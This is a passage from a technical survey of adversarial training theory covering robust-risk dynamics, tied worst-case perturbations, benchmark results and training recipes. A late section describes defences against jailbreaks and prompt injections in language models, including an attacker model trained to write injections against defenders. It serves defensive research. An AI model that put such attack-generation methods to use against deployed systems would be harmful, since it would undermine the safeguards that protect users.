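All three start at the same speed and then separate. At a budget of about 0.178, when the robust disc still has a radius of 0.70, predicting class 0 everywhere becomes the better choice, so the best boundary disappears abruptly. Under curvature flow, the circle would shrink smoothly until it vanished at time ½. So the connection between the robust problem and curvature flow is reliable only for small budgets. In higher dimensions, García Trillos and Murray prove that their full evolution equation gives the global optimum for small ε, provided the equation has a regular solution.

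### A modified scheme that follows the flow for longer

Bungert, Laux and Stinson (2024), in *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training*, change the training problem to obtain curvature flow beyond very small times. Starting from the Bayes classifier A₀, their scheme chooses each new region Aₖ₊₁ to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is a measure of boundary length that gives the exact effect of an attack with budget ε. The second penalises disagreement with the previous classifier Aₖ, weighting each input by its distance from the old boundary divided by ε.

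The boundary can move only because the penalty for disagreement is weighted by distance. Shifting a piece of boundary inwards by a small distance z shortens it in proportion to κz. With the weight, the penalty is z²/(2ε), and the best shift is z = εκ. If each step counts as ε units of time, the boundary moves at speed κ. Without the weight, the penalty is z/ε, which exceeds the gain κz when ε is small, so the boundary would never leave A₀.

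As ε goes to zero, Bungert and colleagues prove that the scheme converges to a flow with inward speed

κ + (∂ρ/∂n)/ρ

for as long as that flow stays smooth. (The minimiser at a step may not be unique, so they select one by solving a strongly convex problem.) The proof assumes densities that are continuously differentiable, with ρ bounded above and away from zero, and a smooth initial region that lies well inside a bounded domain. A finite training set has no density and falls outside the theorem.

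The modified scheme's speed equals the robust optimum's speed multiplied by |∂(ρ₁ − ρ₀)/∂n|/ρ. That factor is small where the mix of classes changes gradually across the boundary, so the robust optimum moves much faster with ε there than the modified scheme does with time. The difference arises because the scheme compares each new classifier with the previous one instead of with the data's labels, which ordinary adversarial training keeps using. In the limit, the labels determine only the starting region, and with evenly spread data a disc eventually shrinks to nothing however clearly the classes differ.

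Bungert and colleagues interpret the scheme as preparing for an attacker with a total budget T who makes moves of size ε and can react to a new classifier up to T/ε times. Each step of the scheme optimises over all possible regions, rather than taking a gradient step on a network's weights. It also needs the distance from every input to the current boundary. Computing this distance takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, but fast attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation can estimate it.

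Neither boundary flow therefore implies that a network's decision boundary gets shorter during adversarial training at a fixed budget. García Trillos and Murray's equation would be relevant to the path of training if a learner raised the budget slowly from zero, solved the robust problem almost exactly at each value, and used a model flexible enough to represent the optimal boundary.

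## Which losses and uncertainty sets satisfy the theorems' conditions

The table lists the main conditions behind each kind of analysis. "No" means that the analysis does not need the condition.

| Analysis | Smoothness | Convex in parameters | Concave in perturbations | Shape of the set | Size of the attack | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow of the robust risk | Differentiable in θ, one worst perturbation per example | No | No | Any compact set | Fixed | Fixed |
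| Small-step SDE | Three derivatives, limited growth | No | No | No set, only a penalty | Shrinks with the step size | Fixed |
| Saddle-point method with multipliers | Differentiable loss | Yes | Strictly | Convex | Fixed | Unlimited |
| Sign attack as a flow | Lipschitz input gradient | Model does not change | No | Maximum-norm ball | Fixed | Fixed attack time |
| Game between distributions | Bounded, Lipschitz gradients | In the distribution over parameters | In the distribution over examples | Bounded domain | Depends on a distance penalty | Fixed for particles, long for equilibrium |
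| Linear model, separable classes | Exponential or logistic loss | Yes | No | Euclidean or maximum-norm ball | Below the margin | Unlimited |
| Linear model, many dimensions | Differentiable robust risk, normal inputs | No | No | Euclidean ball | Fixed | Fixed |
| Wide network, frozen kernel | Smooth activation | In the outputs | No | No set, only an ascent rate | Small | Unlimited |
| Wide network, fixed budget | ReLU allowed | Nearly, close to the initial parameters | No | Any attack inside a given set | Fixed | Finite number of steps |
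| Depth as time, tied attacks | Two derivatives in the state | In the final state | No | Finite list | Fixed | None (condition at an optimum) |
| Budget as time | Smooth data densities | No parameters, any classifier | No | Euclidean ball | Small | Small range of budgets |

Every result in the table with an unlimited horizon requires some form of convexity on the learner's side, which deep networks lack. Esfandiari and colleagues suggest that their strict conditions could be relaxed if weaker convergence is acceptable, but they do not state the resulting theorem. Smoothness is easier to relax. For the saddle-point flow, Cherukuri and colleagues require second derivatives only near a saddle point, provided the gradient is locally Lipschitz everywhere.

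### Two perturbations that tie for worst

Danskin's theorem gives a gradient only if one perturbation is worst, or if all the worst perturbations have the same parameter gradient. Consider a linear model with two weights and a single example, with input (1, 0) and answer 1, under a Euclidean attack with budget 0.5. The second weight is useless on clean data, but the attacker can exploit it. With weights (1, 1) the model fits the example exactly, and the attacker can push the prediction up or down by 0.707. Both attacks give a squared error of 0.5, but their parameter gradients differ:

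pushing up: (1.91, 0.50)

pushing down: (−0.91, 0.50).

Training on the upward attack with a step of 0.1 changes the weights to (0.81, 0.95) and raises the robust risk from 0.50 to 0.66. Training on the downward attack also raises it to 0.66. With either attack, shorter steps raise the risk by less but never lower it. A step against the plain average of the two gradients raises it to 0.52. A mixture of 32% of the upward gradient and 68% of the downward one is (0, 0.5), and a step against this vector shrinks only the useless weight and lowers the risk to 0.48.

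A step against the gradient at a worst perturbation may not lower the robust risk if the risk has a kink at the current parameters. Mądry and colleagues stated that it always does, as a corollary of Danskin's theorem. The theorem implies that a small step along that gradient raises the risk, but the corollary wrongly assumes that a step the other way must then lower it. Cevher, in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning*, illustrates the error with max xδ over |δ| ≤ 1, which equals |x|. At x = 0, choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, but the function rises in both directions. Latorre and colleagues propose computing several attacks and searching for a weighted combination of their gradients that gives a descent direction.

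In continuous time, the flow becomes the differential inclusion

dθ/dt ∈ −{weighted averages of the gradients at all worst perturbations}.

At (1, 1) the allowed velocities are (v, −0.5), with v from −1.91 to 0.91. If the first weight falls below 1, the downward attack becomes the worst and training raises the weight, and if it rises above 1, the upward attack becomes the worst and training lowers it. The first weight therefore stays at 1, while the second shrinks as e^(−t/2) towards the robust solution (1, 0).

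*Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) notes that, for losses convex in θ, ties between worst-case perturbations leave the robust risk with only a subgradient. Convexity still ensures that the differential inclusion has exactly one path from each starting point, with the shortest allowed velocity at almost every time. Gradient descent with small steps zigzags around that path, so individual steps may raise the robust risk even as training approaches the optimum. Networks with smooth activations lose the guarantee of reaching the global optimum, but they keep the unique path as long as their parameters stay bounded, because adding a large enough multiple of ‖θ‖² makes their robust risk convex.

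### Squared, logistic and cross-entropy loss

With squared loss and a linear model, a tie occurs whenever the model fits an example exactly, because pushing the prediction up or down then raises the loss equally. When the attacker's budget is small enough for adversarial training to end at an interpolator, every example is tied. Sabelli avoids ties by averaging over normally distributed inputs, for which an exact fit has probability zero.

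Logistic loss always rises as an example moves towards the wrong side of the boundary, so an attacker limited to a Euclidean ball has one best perturbation unless θ is zero. The loss is smooth and convex in θ, but like every convex loss on a linear model, it does not satisfy the conditions of the saddle-point theorem.

It also violates a growth condition of the SDE theorem. If p is the predicted probability, the term that the condition limits is

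½∇‖∇ₓℓ‖² = (p − y)²θ + (p − y)p(1 − p)‖θ‖²x.

When θ grows in a direction perpendicular to x, p stays constant and the last term grows like ‖θ‖², but the theorem allows only linear growth. The five-feature logistic regression that Gu and Guo used as a test therefore does not satisfy the conditions of their theorem as stated. The usual workaround, altering the loss for very large θ, applies here too.

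Convexity can also depend on the choice of parameters. The negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution is not convex in its mean and covariance, so *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* switches to different parameters before applying Danskin's theorem.

Cross-entropy extends logistic loss to several classes. It depends only on differences between the network's outputs, and it rises when the outputs for the wrong classes increase relative to the output for the correct one. Bertsimas and colleagues show that any loss with these two properties has an upper bound based on the worst output difference for each class. Hinge loss has both properties, but squared error does not.

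However, the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause a mistake. In an example of Cevher's, the model assigns one perturbation of a dog photograph a probability of 0.49 for dog and 0.51 for cat. It assigns another 0.26 for dog and 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25 for three other classes. The loss is 0.71 for the first image and 1.35 for the second, but only the first is misclassified. A worst-case cross-entropy below 0.69 still rules out mistakes, because a mistake requires a probability of at most ½ for the correct class.

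### Euclidean and maximum-norm balls

The maximum-norm and Euclidean balls are both compact and convex, but they produce ties between worst-case perturbations at different weights. In a linear model under a maximum-norm attack, a tie occurs whenever a feature has zero weight, because changing that feature doesn't affect the loss. Robust solutions often have zero weights. Under a Euclidean attack with logistic loss, a tie occurs only when all the weights are zero.

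For images, every pixel must also stay within its valid range. With a maximum-norm budget, the allowed set is still a box, so clipping each pixel gives the nearest allowed point. With a Euclidean budget, programs usually clip the pixels and shrink the perturbation in two separate steps. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* proves that the result is always allowed but not always the nearest allowed point, which is another departure from the theorems on projected attacks.

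### Unions of balls

A defender may want robustness to perturbations in several norms at once. The union of an ℓ₁, a Euclidean and a maximum-norm ball is compact, so Danskin's theorem still applies, but the theorems on the sign attack and on multipliers do not, because the union is not convex. A gradient attack can also get stuck, because moving from a tip of the ℓ₁ ball to a corner of the maximum-norm ball may require passing through weaker perturbations.

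Convexity returns if the loss is convex in the input. The maximum over the union then equals the maximum over its convex hull, so one can use the hull instead. For a linear model, the attacker's largest shift of the prediction is the largest of three penalties:

ε₁·max|θⱼ|, ε₂‖θ‖₂ and ε∞‖θ‖₁.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* uses radii of 12, 0.5 and 0.03 for the ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ balls on CIFAR-10. The Euclidean penalty is then at most 83% of the larger of the other two, because ‖θ‖₂² ≤ ‖θ‖₁·max|θⱼ|. The Euclidean ball therefore makes no difference to a linear model, ignoring the limits on pixel values. It can still matter for a network, whose loss is not convex in the input.

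One simple method trains on the perturbations from all three attacks. For nonnegative losses, the sum of the three worst-case losses is at least the worst-case loss over the union and at most three times that loss. An exact minimiser of the sum therefore has a robust risk at most three times the lowest possible. The 2020 paper builds a single attack that tries a step in each norm, projects each result into the ball for that norm and keeps the one with the highest loss. Networks trained this way reached 47.0% accuracy against the union, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods.

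Training on one uncertainty set may give no protection on another. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* reports that two networks, one trained on Euclidean attacks and the other on attacks that limit perceptual distance, both had 0% accuracy under an ℓ₁ attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

### Word substitutions and other discrete sets

If an attacker on text replaces words with synonyms, the uncertainty set is a finite list of sentences. The attacker cannot move by an infinitesimal amount, so the attack flow, the saddle-point flow and the expansion behind the SDE are undefined. Danskin's theorem still applies because a finite set is compact, and the learner still follows a differential inclusion defined by the convex hull of finitely many gradients.

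*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) applies Latorre and colleagues' objection to text. Making the model less sensitive to one substitution may make it more sensitive to another, so the robust loss can rise after a step. The proposed remedy is again an optimal weighted combination of gradients from several attacks.

The reweighting half of the game between distributions also carries over, because it shifts probability between candidates without moving them. If all n candidates start with equal weight, the attacker's entropy term in the convergence bound is at most ln n. A 20-word sentence with five options for each word has about 95 trillion variants, but ln n is only about 32. The term therefore stays small, although storing a weight for every variant would be impractical.

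Sometimes a continuous set reduces to a discrete one. A convex function reaches its maximum over an ℓ₁ ball at one of the ball's corners, and with M inputs the ball has 2M corners. Bertsimas and colleagues split each layer of a ReLU network into a convex and a concave part to derive an upper bound on the loss that needs only those corners. A handwritten digit with 784 pixels therefore requires 1,568 cases. The bound holds for every perturbation in the ball, which a PGD attack cannot guarantee.

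### Attacks that are only locally optimal

Training on an attack that finds only a local maximum of the loss can increase the robust risk, even when no two inputs tie for the highest loss. In the one-point example of the section on saddle-point dynamics, the attacker stayed at the input 0.5 after the loss at 1.5 had become higher, and this drove θ away from the robust solution. At θ = 1.2, one training step on the input 0.5 with step size 0.1 raises θ to 1.24 and the robust risk from 0.64 to 0.74.

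Mądry and colleagues justify attacks that may find only a local maximum by considering a smaller uncertainty set on which that maximum is global. In this example, inputs from 0.5 to 1.1 form such a set, and the step lowers the worst-case loss there, but this is progress only against a weaker attacker restricted to this set.

An attack can also stop training by returning an input where the parameter gradient is zero. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives the example of the loss max(θx, 0)², with x between −1 and 1. At θ = 1 the worst input is x = 1, but a gradient-based attack that starts at x = 0 stays there because the gradient in x is zero. The gradient in θ is also zero at that input, so θ doesn't change.

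If the loss is convex in θ and every attack comes within τ of the maximum loss, gradient descent on these attacks finds parameters whose robust risk is within τ of the lowest possible, apart from an error that vanishes with the step size. This holds because the tangent to the attacked loss at the current θ is never above the robust risk, and is at most τ below it at that θ.

For networks, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, judge an attack by how much it could still gain. For a maximum-norm budget, their measure is

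c = ε‖∇ₓℓ‖₁ − δ·∇ₓℓ,

the largest further increase in loss that a linear approximation predicts anywhere in the set. If every training attack has c below some bound, they prove that the average squared gradient of the robust risk falls to a floor proportional to that bound. Longer training does not lower the floor.

The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in the perturbation. A strongly concave function has only one local maximum, so the theorem covers an attack that stops early but not one that converges to a local maximum that isn't the global one. In both examples above, c is zero even though the attack is far from the worst possible one.

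### The inner problem in trained networks

When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, the final losses clustered tightly, but the maxima were about as far apart as random points in the uncertainty set, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two maxima, the loss was convex and dipped in the middle. A concave function cannot do this, so the measurements contradict the concavity that several theorems assume. Cevher also shows that perturbations from different starting points stay well apart, while their losses concentrate around a value far above the clean loss.

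Tightly clustered losses suggest that τ is small, at least relative to what PGD can find. But they also imply that many perturbations are nearly tied for the worst. The gradient is still unique when there is a near-tie, but it is reliable only for very short steps, because a longer step can make another perturbation the worst.

Clustered losses also do not prove that PGD finds the true maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* found that combining several attack methods can lower measured accuracy further than any one of them does alone. In one of the paper's comparisons, all four methods succeeded more often when they maximised a margin loss, which compares the correct class with the highest-scoring incorrect class, than when they maximised cross-entropy. One method's success rate rose from 80.5% to 97.0%.

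Wang and colleagues measured c on CIFAR-10 with an eight-layer network and ten-step attacks. Attacks with lower c caused more errors. Early in training most attacks had a low c, but later fewer than 30% ended with c below 0.1, so the attack often failed to find even a local solution to the inner problem. The loss alone is a poor check on the attack, because different attack step sizes gave almost the same distribution of losses but different distributions of c and different robustness.

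Better attacks do not always improve training, however. Replacing PGD with one-step attacks for the first 20 epochs improved the final robustness. Wang and colleagues then trained a wide network on attacks that gradually improved, and it reached 48.7% accuracy against a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% for standard PGD training. The theorem does not explain this gain, because its bound improves only as c falls.

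### What smoothing changes

*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives a more general form of Danskin's theorem, which allows the loss to have kinks in θ, such as those from ReLU and max-pooling layers, if it is Clarke regular. Roughly, this means a kink may bend upwards, like |θ|, but not downwards, like −|θ|. A single ReLU unit can violate this condition. For example, the loss (max(θ, 0) − 1)² is flat for negative θ and starts to fall at zero, which is a downward bend.

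Smooth activations remove these kinks, but they do not make the loss concave or remove ties, which come from the maximum over perturbations. Batch normalisation causes a separate problem because it rescales each example using averages over the mini-batch. Perturbing one image therefore affects the loss on the others, so the joint worst case no longer splits into one maximum per example.

Latorre and colleagues tested their corrected descent direction on CIFAR-10. In networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation, training was more stable than with PGD, and robustness rose faster early on. But PGD training of networks with ReLU and batch normalisation still gave better results, and they say current theory cannot explain why.

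## What the approach has contributed to robust training in practice

The most robust image classifiers of recent years were trained adversarially with PGD attacks, on far more data than Mądry and colleagues used. Their designers chose the training settings by experiment, and none of the settings in the published recipes come from dynamical theory. The theory has had more influence on work with smaller networks, where it has explained several failures and led to a few faster or more stable training methods.

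### Robust accuracy today

Most researchers now measure robustness with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under these attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers. The highest robust accuracies were 75.28% on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels out of 255, and 62.12% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a budget of 4.

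The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and at least one result published elsewhere is higher. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) reached 71.0% on ImageNet in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Two other groups came close to the leaderboard's best on CIFAR-10: Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, and Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. A vision transformer is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The first row of the table is a baseline from *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

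| Data | Network and training | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network, plain adversarial training | 87.57% | 48.18% |
| CIFAR-10 | Larger wide residual network, mostly generated images (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, mostly generated images (Wu and colleagues) | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best on RobustBench | 93.6% | 75.28% |
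| ImageNet | Best on RobustBench | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet | Vision transformer, over a billion web images (Wang and colleagues) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images. Bunzel found that they scored on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture.

Some of the remaining errors on CIFAR-10 arise because the uncertainty set includes images that no longer clearly show their original class. AutoAttack fooled the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify those altered images. By the team's criteria, 727 of them no longer clearly showed an object of the original class. The team estimates that people would classify about 90% of all the altered images correctly, so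 a robust risk near zero is not a sensible goal at this perturbation size.

### The leading recipes

For CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues followed a widely used recipe from 2023. The attack takes ten steps of 2 brightness levels each, which add up to 2.5 times the budget. It multiplies the computation per training step by about nine. The learner minimises the TRADES loss, and the learning rate falls along a cosine curve. The recipe also uses momentum, weight decay, slightly softened labels and a running average of the weights.

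Diffusion models generate most of the training images. The largest run used 300 million different generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy this way would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 current processors.

A vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained on the original CIFAR-10 images alone had 56.9% accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack. Training with nine generated images for every original one raised this to 73.8%. Their best network trained for 10,000 epochs. If an epoch means 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, their reported speed implies that this took about 43 hours on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

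On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used about 15 times the compute of the previous best model. They limited the compute needed by training in two stages. For the record model, the first and much longer stage used small images and a two-step attack, and the second used full-size images and a three-step attack. According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), other leading ImageNet models train for 300 epochs with the AdamW optimiser, a cosine schedule and strong data augmentation.

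### Settings found by search

Theory and practice agree on which way to adjust at least one setting, the learning rate. A search by Bartoldson and colleagues selected a rate of 0.3 for up to 10 million images, 0.2 for up to 200 million and 0.1 for 300 million. In Sabelli's linear model, a lower rate brings training closer to the robust optimum, provided the run is long enough. But calculating the model's ideal schedules requires knowing the optimum in advance, so they could not have replaced the search.

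The stopping rule is also empirical. The 2023 recipe measures accuracy under PGD on 1,024 held-out images after every epoch and keeps the best network. Wu and colleagues used the final network instead, and their smaller transformer still improved from 71.31% to 72.52% under AutoAttack when they extended training from 2,000 to 6,000 epochs. With this much data, robustness had not begun to decline after three times the usual training, though this doesn't refute Fu and Wang's claim that it disappears in the limit of long training.

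Weight averaging resembles the time-averaging in the convergence proof for games between distributions, but only loosely. The proof averages the players' strategies over the whole run, while the CIFAR-10 recipe keeps a running average of a single network's weights over roughly the last 200 updates. Bartoldson and colleagues took weight averaging from work on ordinary training.

None of the three recipes uses an input-gradient penalty, or keeps a perturbation from one training step to the next as the saddle-point flow does. Another method, DALE, does borrow from dynamics. Robey (2024) tested it on a ResNet-18 network in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. DALE's attacker takes Langevin steps, which are gradient steps with added noise that approximate an SDE. Its learner also adjusts a multiplier that balances robustness against clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, DALE beat Robey's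 comparison methods on both measures, but the leading recipes do not use it.

Gu and colleagues concluded that an attack's strength depends on the product of step count and step size. This rule comes from an attack that follows the raw gradient without a budget, and it does not carry over to the attack that practitioners use. In the second training stage of Wang and colleagues, each step was as large as the test budget, so a single step from the clean image could already reach the edge of the uncertainty set. In tests on a smaller network, going from one step to three still raised accuracy against a 20-step attack from 50.6% to 52.5%, probably because the later steps corrected the direction of the first.

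In the first stage, by contrast, one-step and three-step attacks gave this smaller network the same final accuracy, 52.5%. This fits the earlier finding that weak attacks are good enough at the start of training.

Other settings depend on details that the equations leave out. The best weight for the robustness term in TRADES was 5 for wide residual networks but 3 for the transformers of Wu and colleagues. Their transformer also needed the Lion optimiser, with which it reached 94% accuracy on clean images, compared with only 75% with SGD. The equations for adversarial training in the earlier sections describe gradient descent or SGD, not Lion or AdamW.

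### Language and multimodal models

Developers train language models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the material that a model reads. Searching for the worst sequence of words takes a lot of computation, so continuous adversarial training instead uses PGD to perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model, within a Euclidean ball around each one. A second loss term on harmless requests keeps the model useful.

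Fu and Wang, who also worked on the frozen-kernel theory, study this method in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026). They analyse a simplified transformer that solves linear regression problems from examples in its prompt, and prove a bound on its error under attack that falls as the perturbation radius in training grows. The bound also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches different directions, and is lowest when they are neither very large nor very small. Fu and Wang therefore added the variance of these values to the loss as a penalty. In tests on six real language models and six jailbreak attacks, this gave a better balance between robustness and usefulness than the original method.

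This practical change was derived from theory and its code is public, but the bound applies to the trained model, not to its path during training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes related work by Fu and colleagues, who found theoretical and experimental evidence that training on adversarial suffixes of a given length protects against suffixes of up to roughly the square of that length.

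Continuous attacks do not always help. *SecPO* (2026) compared six versions of continuous adversarial training with training on fixed text injections, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Injections succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time after continuous training and 1.8% of the time after training on fixed text. In one version, increasing the attack from five to ten steps lowered the success rate from 3.3% to 2.2%, but the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell from 45.2% to 25.9%. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) uses fewer computing resources by training a small added component instead of all the model's parameters.

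OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes what is probably the largest system in which attacker and defender learn together. A language model, also called GPT-Red, learns to write prompt injections while a varied group of defender models learns to resist them. Training GPT-Red took as much compute as some of the company's largest post-training runs. OpenAI then used the finished attacker to produce training examples for GPT-5.6, which went on to fail on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. That figure measures robustness to the attacker used in training, so it is closer to a surrogate loss than a worst case. On a separate benchmark of its hardest direct injections, GPT-5.6 failed a sixth as often as the company's best model of four months earlier.

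The first stage resembles saddle-point dynamics with several learners, but the second has a fixed attacker. OpenAI presents the method as self-play reinforcement learning and cites no convergence theory. It also uses an adversarially trained model in the agent of its Atlas web browser.

For models that combine images and text, developers mostly add image attacks to existing training methods. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) uses these attacks both to train CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and to teach a multimodal assistant to follow instructions. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) adapts an existing CLIP model by training it on attacked web images and their captions. Its best version averaged 55.84% accuracy on clean images and 38.39% against attacks with a budget of only 1 brightness level.

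### Predictions made before a run

A theory ready for practical use should predict a quantity before training starts, and the prediction should hold on a network of useful size. Other groups should also be able to reproduce the result. The table compares the lines of theory on the first two criteria.

| Line of theory | What it predicts before a run | Where its developers tested it |
|---|---|---|
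| Small-step SDE | Mean and spread of the parameters | Ten-parameter quadratic, five-feature classifier, ten-asset portfolio |
| Saddle-point method | Convergence, without a rate | Wide residual network, with a modified algorithm |
| Attack as a flow | Path of the attack, without an error rate | Fixed models, no adversarial training |
| Game between distributions | Bound on the distance from equilibrium | Two small convolutional networks |
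| Linear models | Learning curves, stopping times, interpolation threshold | Linear models |
| Frozen kernel | Eventual loss of robustness | Infinitely wide networks built from 12,000 images |
| Learning and memorising patches | More robust overfitting when more images are unlearnable | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 |
| Depth as time | Error from reusing the costate | Digit classifier; YOPO itself also on a wide residual network |
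| Budget as time | Best boundary at small budgets | Low-dimensional examples |

The most precise predictions, such as the interpolation threshold of Ribeiro and colleagues, are for linear models. For ordinary networks, the clearest example is Lee and Chung's experiment with unlearnable images, although their theory predicted the direction of the effect but not its size.

Fu and Wang's explanation of robust overfitting came three years after Rice and colleagues described the problem, and it fits the behaviour of ordinary networks poorly.

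Other groups have built on these results mostly with more theory. Seidman and colleagues analysed a variant of YOPO, and Feng and Paudice sharpened Li and colleagues' convergence result for linear classifiers. YOPO and Adv-NTK both have public code, which makes them easier to check than a theorem with a small simulation, but the leading recipes for robust training use neither method.

An empirical formula has done better at prediction. Bartoldson and colleagues modelled the final loss as

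L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are. They fitted the main constants to 40 training runs and the effect of image quality to runs on three further data sets. The formula then accurately predicted the loss on two data sets that they had left out.

The formula also implied that the previous best network was too large for the compute used to train it. With the same compute, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million was about one percentage point more accurate under AutoAttack. The formula does not describe how training reaches its final loss, so it cannot explain a sudden failure during a run.

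### Resetting the weights to their average

Networks trained on one-step attacks sometimes lose almost all their robustness to stronger attacks within one epoch, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) developed a working rule from observations of training dynamics during such a collapse. Pan saved a ResNet-18 network at short intervals as it collapsed. Over 100 mini-batches, its accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while its accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. A network using a running average of its weights kept an accuracy of 44% to 46% under the same attack.

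Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along this line, so its gradient does little to move the weights back, but about 70% of the robustness disappeared. The proposed remedy is to check robustness on held-out images after every epoch and, if it has dropped too far, replace the weights with their average.

Part of the mathematical argument is wrong as stated. Pan models the drift as random steps without a preferred direction and concludes that its running average shrinks over time. But for a random walk, the mean squared distance of the running average from the start also grows, at about a third of the rate for the walk itself. A simpler explanation is that the average moves slowly, covering only 0.05% of the distance to the current weights after each mini-batch. Even if the weights jumped to their new position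 at once, the average would cover only 3.7% of the distance in the roughly 75 mini-batches the collapse takes.

This explanation also fits 4 of 11 earlier runs by other researchers, in which the average collapsed 6 to 24 epochs after the weights did. The rule therefore has to act before the average collapses too, and Pan found that it fails for the simplest one-step training, where the drift has a persistent direction. Combined with a more stable training loss, the rule prevented a lasting collapse in every run. The networks reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 they slightly outperformed a multi-step method with about half the computation. The code is public, but the work dates from November 2026, so other groups have had little time to test it.

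### Explanation without adoption

The results on tied attacks, inexact attacks and constant learning rates each explain why training can stall or even raise the robust risk. They help practitioners decide whether to change the attack, the learning rate or the length of training, even if they don't use the theory's algorithm. The best values still have to come from experiments.

One argument against giving the theory much weight in practice is that its models are small and its attacks often differ from real ones. Several analyses shrink the attack along with the learner's step size, or replace the attack budget with an ascent rate or a penalty on distance. These changes make the equations easier to solve but alter the robust optimisation problem, whereas the leading training methods for images keep a fixed budget and take several large attack steps.

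The theories also mostly treat the data set and architecture as fixed, while much of the recent progress has come from changing them. Liu's survey of robustness, though sympathetic to the dynamical-systems view, lists it among methods for the future.
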